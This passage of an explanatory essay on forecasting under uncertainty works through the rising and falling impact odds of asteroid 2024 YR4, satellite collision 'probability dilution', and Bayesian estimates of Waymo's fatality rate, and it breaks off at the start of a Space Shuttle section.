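Joint forecasts of several events can distinguish epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents who both give a coin a two-thirds chance of heads. One is sure that the coin has exactly that bias. The other thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it always lands heads and a one-third chance that it always lands tails. The first agent gives five tails in a row a probability of 0.4 percent and the second gives it 33 percent, so five tosses could provide strong evidence against one of them. Scoring a series of single forecasts, each updated after the last result, can also distinguish the agents, since multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of the whole series.

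Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a method for training models. A model predicts two independent outcomes of the same process, and is given the first before it predicts the second. If having the first outcome improves its prediction of the second, the model had not fully learned the process. A judge could test the dam forecasters the same way by asking each for a forecast for dam B if dam A fails. Paul would raise his forecast sharply, while Ruth would barely change hers.

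Checking those answers against real failures would take many dams. Even on Paul's view, both dams would fail in the same year in only about one in 1,200 pairs. The pairs would also have to come from many designs, because either all dams of a design have the flaw or none do.

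## Why the impact odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 rose before they fell

In early 2025, it seemed that asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres wide, might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The asteroid's path was practically settled, so astronomers could remove most of their uncertainty by measuring it more precisely. Yet as they measured it, the odds of an impact rose for more than seven weeks, from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 32, and then fell almost to zero within days.

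The ATLAS asteroid survey discovered 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. Borzych (2025) recounts what followed in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA. Centres at NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS in Italy calculate impact odds independently. All three soon put the chance of impact at about 0.05 percent, and on 27 January they agreed that it had passed 1 percent. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network notified the United Nations, which it had never done outside an exercise. The odds peaked on 18 February, at 3.1 percent by NASA's calculation, 2.8 percent by ESA's and 2.3 percent by NEODyS's. Within a week, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* gave a chance of 0.004 percent,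 and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gave 0.001 percent.

The odds of a hit on the Moon rose as the Earth odds fell, because the asteroid's possible positions moved away from Earth but still included the Moon. They were about 4 percent and slowly rising when the asteroid faded from view, according to ESA's *Will asteroid 2024 YR4 hit the Moon?* (2025). Most people expected to wait until 2028 for another look. But in February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope managed to detect the asteroid again, and on 5 March NASA (2026) ruled out a Moon impact. NASA's figures were:

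| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 | Chance of hitting the Moon in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | – |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | – |
| 27 January | over 1% | – |
| 18 February | 3.1% | – |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| Mid-2025 | ruled out | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | ruled out | ruled out |

### From telescope images to a probability

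To calculate the impact probability, observers first measure the asteroid's position against the background stars in each image and estimate the error of that measurement. A computer then finds the orbit that best fits all the positions, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Many slightly different orbits fit almost as well, so the computer projects the whole range of them forward to December 2032. This gives a long, narrow region of possible positions, some more probable than others. The impact probability is the share of the total probability that falls on Earth.

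The simplest way to find that share is to draw many orbits at random from the range and count how many hit. This is slow when the odds are small, so the centres use shortcuts. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) applies one such method to 2024 YR4. The method accounts for the region's curvature, finds the possible asteroid on the region's main line that comes closest to Earth, and searches from there for an orbit that hits.

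Old observations can matter as much as new ones. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) explains that by the end of January, astronomers had many precise recent positions, and the accuracy of the forecast depended mostly on the few from around the time of discovery. Observers therefore measured those early images again, and the ATLAS team found a faint streak in one from 25 December. In 2004, the impact odds of Apophis, a much larger asteroid, had reached almost 3 percent when a similar search turned up images taken three months before its discovery. Those images ruled out the impact within days.

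Almost all the uncertainty about 2024 YR4 was epistemic. The asteroid's path depends almost entirely on gravity. The main exception is a slight push that arises because the asteroid absorbs sunlight and gives off the heat unevenly. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) found that allowing for this push widened the error in the 2032 position by only 5 percent. The push isn't random either, since it depends on the asteroid's size, spin and surface, which astronomers can measure. The working assumption here is close to the determinist's view of coins and dams, that all uncertainty is ignorance.

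If astronomers knew the orbit exactly, the chance of a hit would be either zero or one, so the aleatory term in the law of total variance is practically zero. The epistemic share of the variance in the 3.1 percent forecast was therefore close to 100 percent, compared with about 1 percent for Clara's levee.

In early February, the space agencies' planning group decided that it was too soon to recommend a mission to deflect the asteroid. It planned to look again around the end of April, when the asteroid would fade from view. By then the odds would probably be much lower or much higher, and little time would have been lost. With a 3 percent risk that came from chance, the group would not have had this reason to wait.

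The odds also depended on judgment. Around 21 January, the three centres put the odds of impact at 0.5, 0.99 and 0.89 percent. Some observatories had sent positions without error estimates, and others had used outdated star catalogues, so each centre had to decide how much to trust their data. The centres' analysts met to compare data weights, rejected observations and timing errors, and their results soon moved closer together. No centre's region of possible positions accounted for this model uncertainty.

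### Why the odds rise and then collapse

The rise and fall appear even in one dimension. Suppose the asteroid will cross a certain line, and the only question is where. The best estimate of the crossing point is a distance d from the centre of the target, with a standard error of s, and the errors follow a normal distribution. If the target has a width w that is small compared with s, then

P(hit) ≈ w / (s√(2π)) × exp(−d²/2s²)

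A smaller error has two effects. It concentrates the probability near the best estimate, which raises the first factor. It also puts the target more standard errors away from the best estimate, which lowers the second. To find where the two effects balance, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to s:

−1/s + d²/s³ = 0, so s = d

While the error s is larger than the distance d, better measurements raise the odds. The odds peak at about 0.24 w/d when s equals d, then fall rapidly as s shrinks further, because the exponent contains the square of d/s.

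The formula can be applied to the odds of a Moon impact. De Wit and colleagues describe the asteroid's 2032 position with one coordinate. Before the 2026 observations, the best estimate was −269,000 km with a standard error of 23,000 km, and the asteroid would hit the Moon if the true value lay between −260,500 and −257,870 km. So w is 2,630 km and d is about 9,800 km. The formula gives 4.2 percent, close to NASA's 4.3 percent. The next table shows the odds for other standard errors with the same best estimate.

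| Standard error | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 1.0% |
| 50,000 km | 2.1% |
| 23,000 km (actual, mid-2025) | 4.2% |
| 9,800 km | 6.5% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 3,000 km | 0.2% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

On the day the odds of an Earth impact peaked, ESA (2025) explained why they had risen. As astronomers narrowed down the region where the asteroid could pass, Earth filled a larger fraction of it. The odds would drop quickly if Earth turned out to lie outside that region.

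In practice, the best estimate moves too. The Webb observations of February 2026 reduced the standard error to 720 km and moved the best estimate about 11,600 km further from the Moon, to −280,610 km. This change was unremarkable, at only half the old standard error, but the nearest edge of the Moon's window was now 28 of the new standard errors from the best estimate. NASA stressed that the orbit hadn't shifted and only the estimate had improved.

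While the Earth odds were rising, astronomers became more certain of the orbit but less certain of whether the asteroid would hit. The variance of the yes-or-no outcome rose sixtyfold, from 0.0005 in December to 0.030 on 18 February. Its entropy, another measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.006 to 0.2 bits. Both changes were possible because a hit on any particular small target is very unlikely when the orbit is poorly known, so a forecaster can be quite sure of a miss while knowing little about the path.

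### Why a forecaster should not expect a rise

ESA called the rise and fall of the odds a well-understood pattern, so it seems like a forecaster could exploit it. If the odds of an impact are 1 percent and will probably rise next week, why not raise them today?

A coherent forecaster can't, for the same reason that Clara couldn't lower her forecast ahead of an expected quiet year. Today's forecast must equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, each weighted by its probability:

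P(hit) = Σ P(data) × P(hit | data)

The equation is the rule for adding the probabilities of separate cases, which here cover everything the next observations might show. A likely rise must therefore be balanced by possible falls.

New observations of an asteroid usually move the best estimate of its path as well as shrinking the error. Averaged over all possible moves, the impact odds don't change. Suppose the best estimate is exactly on the target and new observations halve the error. The odds would double if the estimate didn't move, but it would typically move by about 0.87 of the old error, which would cut the odds to less than half their original value.

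The 2026 Webb observations can be treated as a single draw of this kind. Given the earlier orbit estimate and the precision Webb achieved, there was about an 89 percent chance that the odds of a Moon impact would fall below 0.1 percent, a 4 percent chance that they would jump above 50 percent, and a 7 percent chance that they would land in between. The average of the possible new odds, weighted by how likely each was, is 4.2 percent, the same as the forecast before the observations.

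The rule also limits how often large rises can happen. Suppose the odds are now p, and a forecaster stops updating if they ever reach some higher value q. If this happens with probability c, the final forecast averages at least c × q, and that can't be more than p. So

c ≤ p/q

Starting from 0.05 percent, the odds for 2024 YR4 had at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 1 percent, and at most a 1.6 percent chance of reaching 3.1 percent. Anyone who had singled out this asteroid on the day of its discovery should have been surprised by the rise. But surveys find many asteroids with tiny impact odds, and the public hears only about the few whose odds climb, because most fall to zero without publicity. The pattern ESA describes is typical of those few. Even for them, the odds are as likely to fall next as the rule requires.

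One forecast in Borzych's review seems to break this limit. In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated future observations and found a 70 percent chance that the odds would pass 1 percent. That forecast is coherent only if the odds were already at least 0.7 percent. NASA's figure was only 0.55 percent on 21 January, and it was probably lower still when he ran the simulation, since Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, described the odds as rising steadily until the 27th. The mismatch is modest, and the simulation could have used different data weights or error estimates from those behind the published odds. Still, it suggests that the published figure was a little low, judged by the analysts' own expectations.

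Farnocchia's later simulation, presented on 4 February, fits the rule better. It showed that the odds would probably fall below 0.1 percent while the asteroid was still visible, but in the worst case would exceed 20 percent. The forecasts also depended on which telescopes were available. A radar specialist told Borzych that observations from the Arecibo radio telescope, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have taken the asteroid off the risk list early on, in which case nobody would have seen a 3 percent forecast.

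### When ignorance looks like safety

The December forecast of 0.05 percent was low because astronomers knew so little about the orbit. Satellite operators have a more serious version of this problem when they calculate, as they routinely do, the probability that two objects in orbit will collide. The errors in their tracking data are usually much larger than the satellites, and beyond a certain point, larger errors give a lower probability. Engineers call this probability dilution. The asteroid's impact odds rose at first because the same effect happened in reverse, with better data giving a higher probability.

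Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that it makes the calculated probability a misleading measure of risk. Let R be the combined radius of the two satellites and S the error in their relative position, the same in both directions. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the calculated probability is only

1 − exp(−R²/2S²)

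If S is ten times R, this is 0.5 percent. An operator with data of that quality will always be at least 99.5 percent confident of a miss, even when the satellites are about to collide. Balch and colleagues report that errors of more than ten times the satellites' size are normal.

Even a low alarm threshold can fail to warn of a collision when the error is large. A NASA team treated any pass with a collision probability above 0.044 percent as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated how often this threshold would give warning of a head-on collision. It would do so 91 percent of the time with an error of ten times the objects' combined radius, 65 percent of the time at 20 times the radius, and never beyond about 34 times. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, there would be no warning until the error fell below about 170 metres.

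They then proved that the problem extends far beyond satellites. Their false confidence theorem applies to any posterior given by an ordinary probability density. Whatever the parameter's true value, there is some false statement about it that will almost always receive high posterior probability, however strictly one defines "almost always" and "high".

To prove this, suppose the posterior density almost always stays below some ceiling η. An interval of length α/η around the true value then almost always has a posterior probability of at most η × α/η, which is α. So the analyst gives a probability of at least 1 − α to the false statement that the true value lies outside the interval.

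Balch and colleagues conclude that on this matter "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong." Frequentists apply probability only to repeatable random events, which excludes the position of a satellite already on its path. Balch and colleagues propose that operators draw a region around each satellite that contains its true position 99.9 percent of the time, and manoeuvre whenever the regions overlap. If the error estimates are right, at most 0.23 percent of close passes will end in collision over the long run, even when the data are poor.

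A Bayesian can reasonably reply to the theorem that only somebody who already knew the truth could pick out the false statement used in the proof. An analyst who chooses a tiny interval without knowing a parameter's true value, and says the parameter lies outside it, will nearly always be right. Balch and colleagues would answer that in their field the question determines the tiny interval, because a collision happens only if the satellites come within a few metres of each other.

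A Bayesian would ask how often a collision follows a given forecast. Consider 1,000 passes, each with a calculated collision probability of 0.5 percent. If every small offset between the two objects was about equally likely before tracking, around five of these passes will end in a collision, so the forecast is well calibrated. It fails to warn of most collisions when the data are poor because poor data can't distinguish them from the far more numerous safe passes.

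On this view, the operator should also base the decision on the low probability. Suppose a collision would cost $100 million and a manoeuvre costs $100,000. With an error of 50 times R, the probability of collision is at most 0.02 percent, so the expected loss is at most $20,000 and the operator should not manoeuvre. An operator who followed a rule based on overlapping regions would manoeuvre, and about 4,999 of every 5,000 such manoeuvres would be unnecessary. Better tracking, however, could be worth up to nearly $20,000 for this one pass. Balch and colleagues also recommend that operators gather more data before deciding when there is time.

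The Bayesian reply seems right about single decisions, provided that the prior matches the real traffic and the stated errors are accurate. Balch and colleagues are right that a low collision probability is not by itself evidence of safety. An operator also needs to know whether it is low because the satellites will clearly miss or because their positions are too uncertain. NASA gave 2024 YR4 similar impact odds on 21 January (0.55 percent) and 20 February (0.28 percent). In January Farnocchia predicted that the odds would rise further, but in February simulations showed that another rise was unlikely.

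### Asteroids that nobody has found

Forecasting whether an unknown asteroid will hit Earth is a different kind of forecast. Farnocchia puts the average time between impacts of this size at about 5,000 years, or a 0.02 percent chance in any one year. For objects about 10 metres wide, de Wit and colleagues cite an average of one impact a decade. If impacts follow a Poisson process, that gives a 9.5 percent chance of at least one in the coming year.

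Chance accounts for nearly all the uncertainty about whether an impact will happen next year. Even if the 5,000-year figure were uncertain enough to give the yearly rate a standard deviation of half its mean, epistemic uncertainty would make up only about 0.005 percent of the forecast's variance. Knowing the rate exactly would therefore barely improve the forecast.

Yet each undiscovered asteroid follows a path as definite as that of 2024 YR4. Its impact counts as chance only because the model uses a rate instead of individual orbits. A survey gradually replaces that rate with information about individual asteroids, much as the seepage sensor did for Ruth's dams. Borzych expects two new observatories, the NEO Surveyor space telescope and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current instruments do.

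Some of those discoveries will leave astronomers with impact odds they can't quickly resolve. De Wit and colleagues imagined a 10-metre asteroid on the same orbit as 2024 YR4. It would have been bright enough to discover in December 2024, but too faint for any ground-based telescope by early February, when the odds of an Earth impact were above 1 percent. Without Webb, the forecast would have stayed there until the asteroid came back. Waiting would not have lowered it the way quiet years lower Clara's forecast, because astronomers would learn nothing more about the orbit while they couldn't see the asteroid.

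More discoveries should also lead to more alarms. If forecasts are well calibrated, about one in 100 asteroids that reach impact odds of 1 percent will hit. Farnocchia therefore estimates that an alarm like this one, for an asteroid of this size, should occur about once in 50 years, 100 times as often as an impact. At that rate, an alarm would be followed by an impact about once in 5,000 years.

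## Estimating the fatality rate of driverless cars as the miles add up

The fatality rate of driverless cars can be estimated only from how often people die, whereas astronomers could work out whether 2024 YR4 would hit Earth by measuring its orbit more precisely. Deaths are rare per mile even when humans drive. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. In *Driving to safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate is no higher.

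If nobody dies, the 3/n bound for a record without events gives the answer. To rule out the human rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile with 95 percent confidence, the cars must drive

n ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Each death raises the required mileage, because the cars must drive far enough that human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of so few deaths over the same distance. One death raises it to 435 million miles, two to 578 million and ten to 1.6 billion.

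If the cars are only slightly safer than people, the distances are much longer. Kalra and Paddock found that cars 20 percent safer would need about 5 billion miles to show that they are safer. Over that distance, one would expect 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the cars. The gap of 11 is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the cars' count (√43), and 1.645 standard deviations is the usual threshold for 95 percent confidence. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, over which one would expect about 96 deaths.

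*Driving to safety* calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop would need 400 years to cover those 8.8 billion miles. In the SystemSafety mailing list's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread, a contributor asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, saying that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would need 14 years. The question was fair, because the robotaxi company Waymo drove 51 million miles without a human driver between April and June 2026, more than twice what RAND's hypothetical fleet would cover in a year.

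*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like the 5-billion-mile one use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low numbers of crashes. At 43 deaths, an exact Poisson calculation adds only about 2 percent to the distance. The error matters at two or three deaths, so the figures below use the exact method.

### Waymo's miles and its fatal crashes

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, publishes its driverless mileage, which most of its competitors do not. The total was 7.1 million miles in October 2023, 56.7 million in January 2025 and 220.6 million in March 2026. In September, Waymo reported its latest total, 271.3 million miles through June 2026. That is close to RAND's 275 million, but people have died in crashes during those miles.

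Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and found no fatal crashes.

The first came on 19 January 2025 in San Francisco. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an empty Waymo and a car behind it had stopped at a red light when an SUV hit them at high speed, killing one person. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. Waymo's report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a motorcycle running into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. Another car then hit the rider, who died in hospital. Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies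 after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*, reported that a pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026 after an SUV threw him into a Waymo. But this death came after June, and Waymo's 271.3 million miles don't include Dallas.

That makes two known fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but it reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.8 percent. That implies 58 such crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo, so Waymo had at most three fatal crashes, unless there were others for which it could not get a police report.

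Neither crash looks like Waymo's fault. Both still count here because the figures for human drivers also include drivers who were hit by someone else. Researchers could fairly exclude these two crashes only if they also excluded those drivers.

RAND's benchmark also needs correcting, because it counts deaths on all American roads, while the Waymo record counts vehicles in fatal crashes on ordinary streets in a few cities. Teoh and colleagues give comparable figures for human drivers: 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice RAND's rate, partly because a crash between two cars counts twice. Against this benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would have been enough. With two fatal crashes, the requirement is 286 million miles, and at the end of June Waymo was less than a month short of it. A third fatal crash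 in the same cities would raise the requirement to 352 million.

### How the range of plausible rates narrowed

The same record can be analyzed with Bayesian Gamma-Poisson updating. If the prior treats every rate as equally likely, the posterior after k fatal crashes in n miles is Gamma(k + 1, n). The table lists rates as vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

| Date | Driverless miles | Fatal crashes | Mean rate | 90 percent range | Probability that the rate is below the human 2.2 |
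|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 0 | 14 | 0.7 to 42 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 50 million | 0 | 2.0 | 0.10 to 6.0 | 67% |
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | 1 | 3.5 | 0.6 to 8.4 | 36% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 2 | 1.4 | 0.37 to 2.9 | 86% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 2 | 1.1 | 0.30 to 2.3 | 94% |

The San Francisco crash nearly halved the probability that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers, even though the Waymo involved was stationary. Another year and a half of driving raised the probability to 94 percent.

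The answer still depends somewhat on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance suggests, gives more weight to low rates and raises the last figure from 94 to 96 percent. Whether the record passes the customary 95 percent therefore depends on the choice of prior, which the data can't settle.

### Why commoner crashes give an answer sooner

Researchers can show that driverless cars have fewer injuries than human drivers long before they can show the same for deaths, because under the 3/n bound the distance needed is inversely proportional to the human rate, which is lower for deaths. The next table uses Waymo's rates and benchmarks through June 2026 for the first three kinds of crash, and the IIHS benchmark for fatal crashes. Each row includes the more serious crashes of its kind.

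| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Crashes expected from humans | Waymo's crashes | Crash-free miles needed to beat the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | 0.8 million |
| Any airbag deployed | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 1.9 million |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 14 million |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 0.007 | 6 | 2 | 136 million |

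Waymo's injury rate is based on 183 injury crashes, so its standard error is only about 7 percent. The difference from human drivers was already clear at 7.1 million miles, when *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against 2.80 for humans. Waymo had about three injury crashes over a distance in which humans would have had 20. At the same mileage, the plausible range for the fatal-crash rate still ran from 0.7 to 42.

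The figure for serious injuries is less certain. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms the injury, and some reports may still be missing. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a crash that might be added to the count. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Adding this crash would increase Waymo's count by a third, but the total would still be far below 58.

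Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, so the IIHS study is a useful check, although it too relies on Waymo's mileage. Comparisons with human drivers are difficult because driverless car companies report scrapes that a human driver would never mention. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of the 736 that were real crashes on public roads with the automation in control, they judged that only 22 percent would have been reported. Excluding crashes that involved other companies or had a human supervisor on board left 64 in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles.

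Waymo had 1.28 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68 percent fewer, with a 95 percent range of 60 to 75 percent. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent. Judging each incident from a short and often redacted description is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful cases against Waymo. They also point out that nearly half the Waymos in these crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The injury figure therefore somewhat overstates how well the cars drive.

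### From injuries to deaths

It is tempting to use the plentiful injuries to estimate the scarce deaths. This requires an assumption: that the share of injury crashes that kill someone is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. In symbols,

fatal-crash rate = injury-crash rate × share of injury crashes that are fatal

If the share of injury crashes that are fatal has stayed the same, the fatal-crash rate has fallen by 82 percent, like the injury rate, from 2.2 to about 0.4 per 100 million miles. But the same reasoning from serious injuries, which fell by 95 percent, gives about 0.1. The observed rate is 0.7, from two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If the true rate were 0.1, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in that distance would be only about 4 percent. So the fatal share has probably changed for at least one of these types of crash.

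The fatal share may be lower for Waymo's cars. Waymo points out that their driving is free of speeding, drunkenness and distraction, which are among the main causes of road deaths. Its researchers also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with a Waymo. The Waymo avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

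But a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind. Waymo's rate of injury crashes at intersections is 96 percent lower than that of human drivers, but its rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is only 48 percent lower. In both fatal crashes, other people ran into the Waymo or into the cars behind it. If careful driving prevents the milder crashes but not those caused by other people's recklessness, the remaining crashes could be deadlier on average.

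Using the injury record therefore shifts most of the uncertainty from the crash rate to the fatal share. The 90 percent range from the fatal crashes alone, 0.30 to 2.3, extends almost a factor of three on either side of its middle, so injuries can narrow it only if the forecaster knows the fatal share to better than a factor of three. The 183 injuries on record already determine the injury rate so closely that knowing it exactly would hardly improve the estimate.

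Companies testing cars with a human on board used to count disengagements, in which the human takes over, as a proxy for safety. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that fewer disengagements do not imply a safer car, because as the software improves, the humans trust it more and may be slower to intervene when they should. Injuries are a much better proxy because they measure harm directly, but they are still imperfect.

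### The least favourable prior

Engineers could also need fewer test miles if they already have evidence from simulations or from verifying a simple backup system that stops the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that such evidence rarely justifies a complete prior distribution, and that choosing one for convenience adds undefended assumptions. When few deaths have been recorded, those assumptions can determine the estimated fatality rate.

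Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs. It then finds the prior that fits those beliefs but gives the least confidence in the safety claim. In their main example, the claim is that the cars' death rate is no higher than RAND's figure for human drivers. The assessor is 90 percent sure that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and accepts that no car can have a death rate below 1 in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail.

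With no deaths so far, the least favourable prior has just two points. It puts 90 percent of the probability on cars that only just meet the goal, because even safer cars would be likelier to have a clean record. It puts the other 10 percent on cars barely worse than humans, because more dangerous ones would be easier to rule out. If ε is the goal and p the human rate, the odds that the cars are safe after n miles without a death are

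odds = 9 × e^((p − ε)n)

Confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. If the assessor is only 10 percent sure that the cars meet the goal, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the distance rises to 476 million miles. The reduction therefore comes from the engineers' confidence, and is justified only as far as the evidence supports that confidence.

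Zhao and colleagues next suppose that there have been 43 deaths and that the claim is that the cars are at least 20 percent safer than humans. Supporting this claim takes 6.4 billion miles with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, and 79 billion with theirs. Their method, which had the advantage when there were no deaths, now needs 10 to 20 times more miles than the others they compare.

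The least favourable prior now puts the 90 percent on nearly perfect cars, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Such cars would almost never cause 43 deaths, so the deaths are overwhelming evidence that the cars are not this safe. The assessor can regain confidence only after the cars have driven an enormous distance.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the extra miles serve public safety. But the number of miles depends heavily on a floor that hardly anyone could estimate well. If the floor were 1 in 10¹² miles instead of 1 in 10¹⁵, the formula would require about 45 billion miles instead of 79 billion. For Waymo's two fatal crashes and the IIHS benchmark, the original beliefs would require about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 286 million by the usual method. This seems too harsh, because few assessors would divide their beliefs between near perfection and human-level danger after seeing two fatal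 crashes. Zhao and colleagues' method lets assessors add further beliefs, and each one they can justify makes the result less pessimistic.

### New software, new cities and motorways

All these calculations assume that Waymo's fatality rate is fixed. But the company keeps updating its software and entering new cities, and each change may alter the rate. According to the 2019 paper on road testing, a redesign after a death could make the earlier data obsolete. If the rate changes over time (non-stationarity), past miles are less informative about future ones.

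Cars that share software can share a flaw, as all of Paul's dams might, and recent recalls show that this concern is real. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Another recall, in December 2025, was meant to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began investigating that fix in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had installed it. Nobody reported a collision.

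Waymo replies that pooling software versions is normal. Studies of automatic emergency braking often combine data from several manufacturers, and splitting the miles by software release would leave too few for each. Most of the miles are also recent. The fleet had driven 96 million miles by June 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, so about 65 percent of the 271.3 million came in the following year. Waymo also says it assesses each new release before the cars use it.

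These are good reasons to trust the pooled figure as a summary of the record so far. Its reliability as a forecast for the next release depends on Waymo's internal checks, which the crash record can test only after the release. Waymo treats the safety of a new release as a separate question from its overall record.

More common types of crash also help, because they can reveal a change sooner. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have been expected to have about two over the same distance, with a 15 percent chance of having none, so this alone is weak evidence that Waymo's safety advantage carried over to Atlanta. But Waymo also had only about 7 injury crashes there, compared with an expected 56 for human drivers, which is strong evidence that it did. Small samples can also make Waymo look less safe than it is. Teoh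 and colleagues found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers in Austin, but Waymo's rate was based on two crashes.

Waymo leaves motorways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them, but 22 percent of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened there. Inferring a motorway death rate from driving on city streets would require another untested assumption about how the death rates on the two kinds of road are related.

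Zhao and colleagues extend their method to such changes by asking how sure the assessor is that the new version or city is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99 percent sure needs 19 million miles with the new version, and one who is 80 percent sure needs 170 million. That is more than the 69 million needed to test the old version from scratch, because the assessor strongly believed that the old version met the safety goal but has only a weaker belief that the new one is no more dangerous than the old.

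More success with the old version can increase the miles required of the new one. A very long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, which makes it more likely that the new one is worse. This effect comes from looking for the least favourable prior, but it is sensible to treat the old version's record as evidence about the new one only to the extent that there is reason to think the two are alike.

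### The rate and the next month

In the spring of 2026, Waymo was driving about 17 million miles a month in these cities. Averaging over the June posterior gives a 17 percent chance of at least one fatal crash in a month at that pace. If the true rate were known to be 1.1 per 100 million miles, the chance would still be about 17 percent. Epistemic uncertainty accounts for only 6 percent of the variance in next month's count of fatal crashes, so even billions of miles of further data would remove little of the uncertainty about that count.

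A fatal crash next month would raise the estimated rate from 1.1 to 1.4, and a month without one would lower it to 1.04. Neither change would be much evidence about whether the cars had become more dangerous. Yet Teoh and colleagues note that single crashes were enough to shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise. An investigation can justify a shutdown if it finds a flaw that the crash count could not reveal, but the count alone would rarely justify one.

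Uncertainty about the rate matters far more for a decision about the whole country. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If driverless cars covered all of them at a rate within the current 90 percent range, between 9,600 and 74,000 vehicles a year would be in fatal crashes, compared with about 71,000 at the human rate for city streets. Chance would raise or lower the yearly total by only a few hundred.

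## What each Space Shuttle flight said about the risk of the next

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two Shuttles with everyone on board. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003, at the end of the 113th. Waymo had driven more than 50 million miles before its first fatal crash, but NASA had only 24 flights to judge the risk from before it lost Challenger. By the 3/n bound, 24 safe flights rule out only risks above about 12 percent per flight.

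### Estimates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 9

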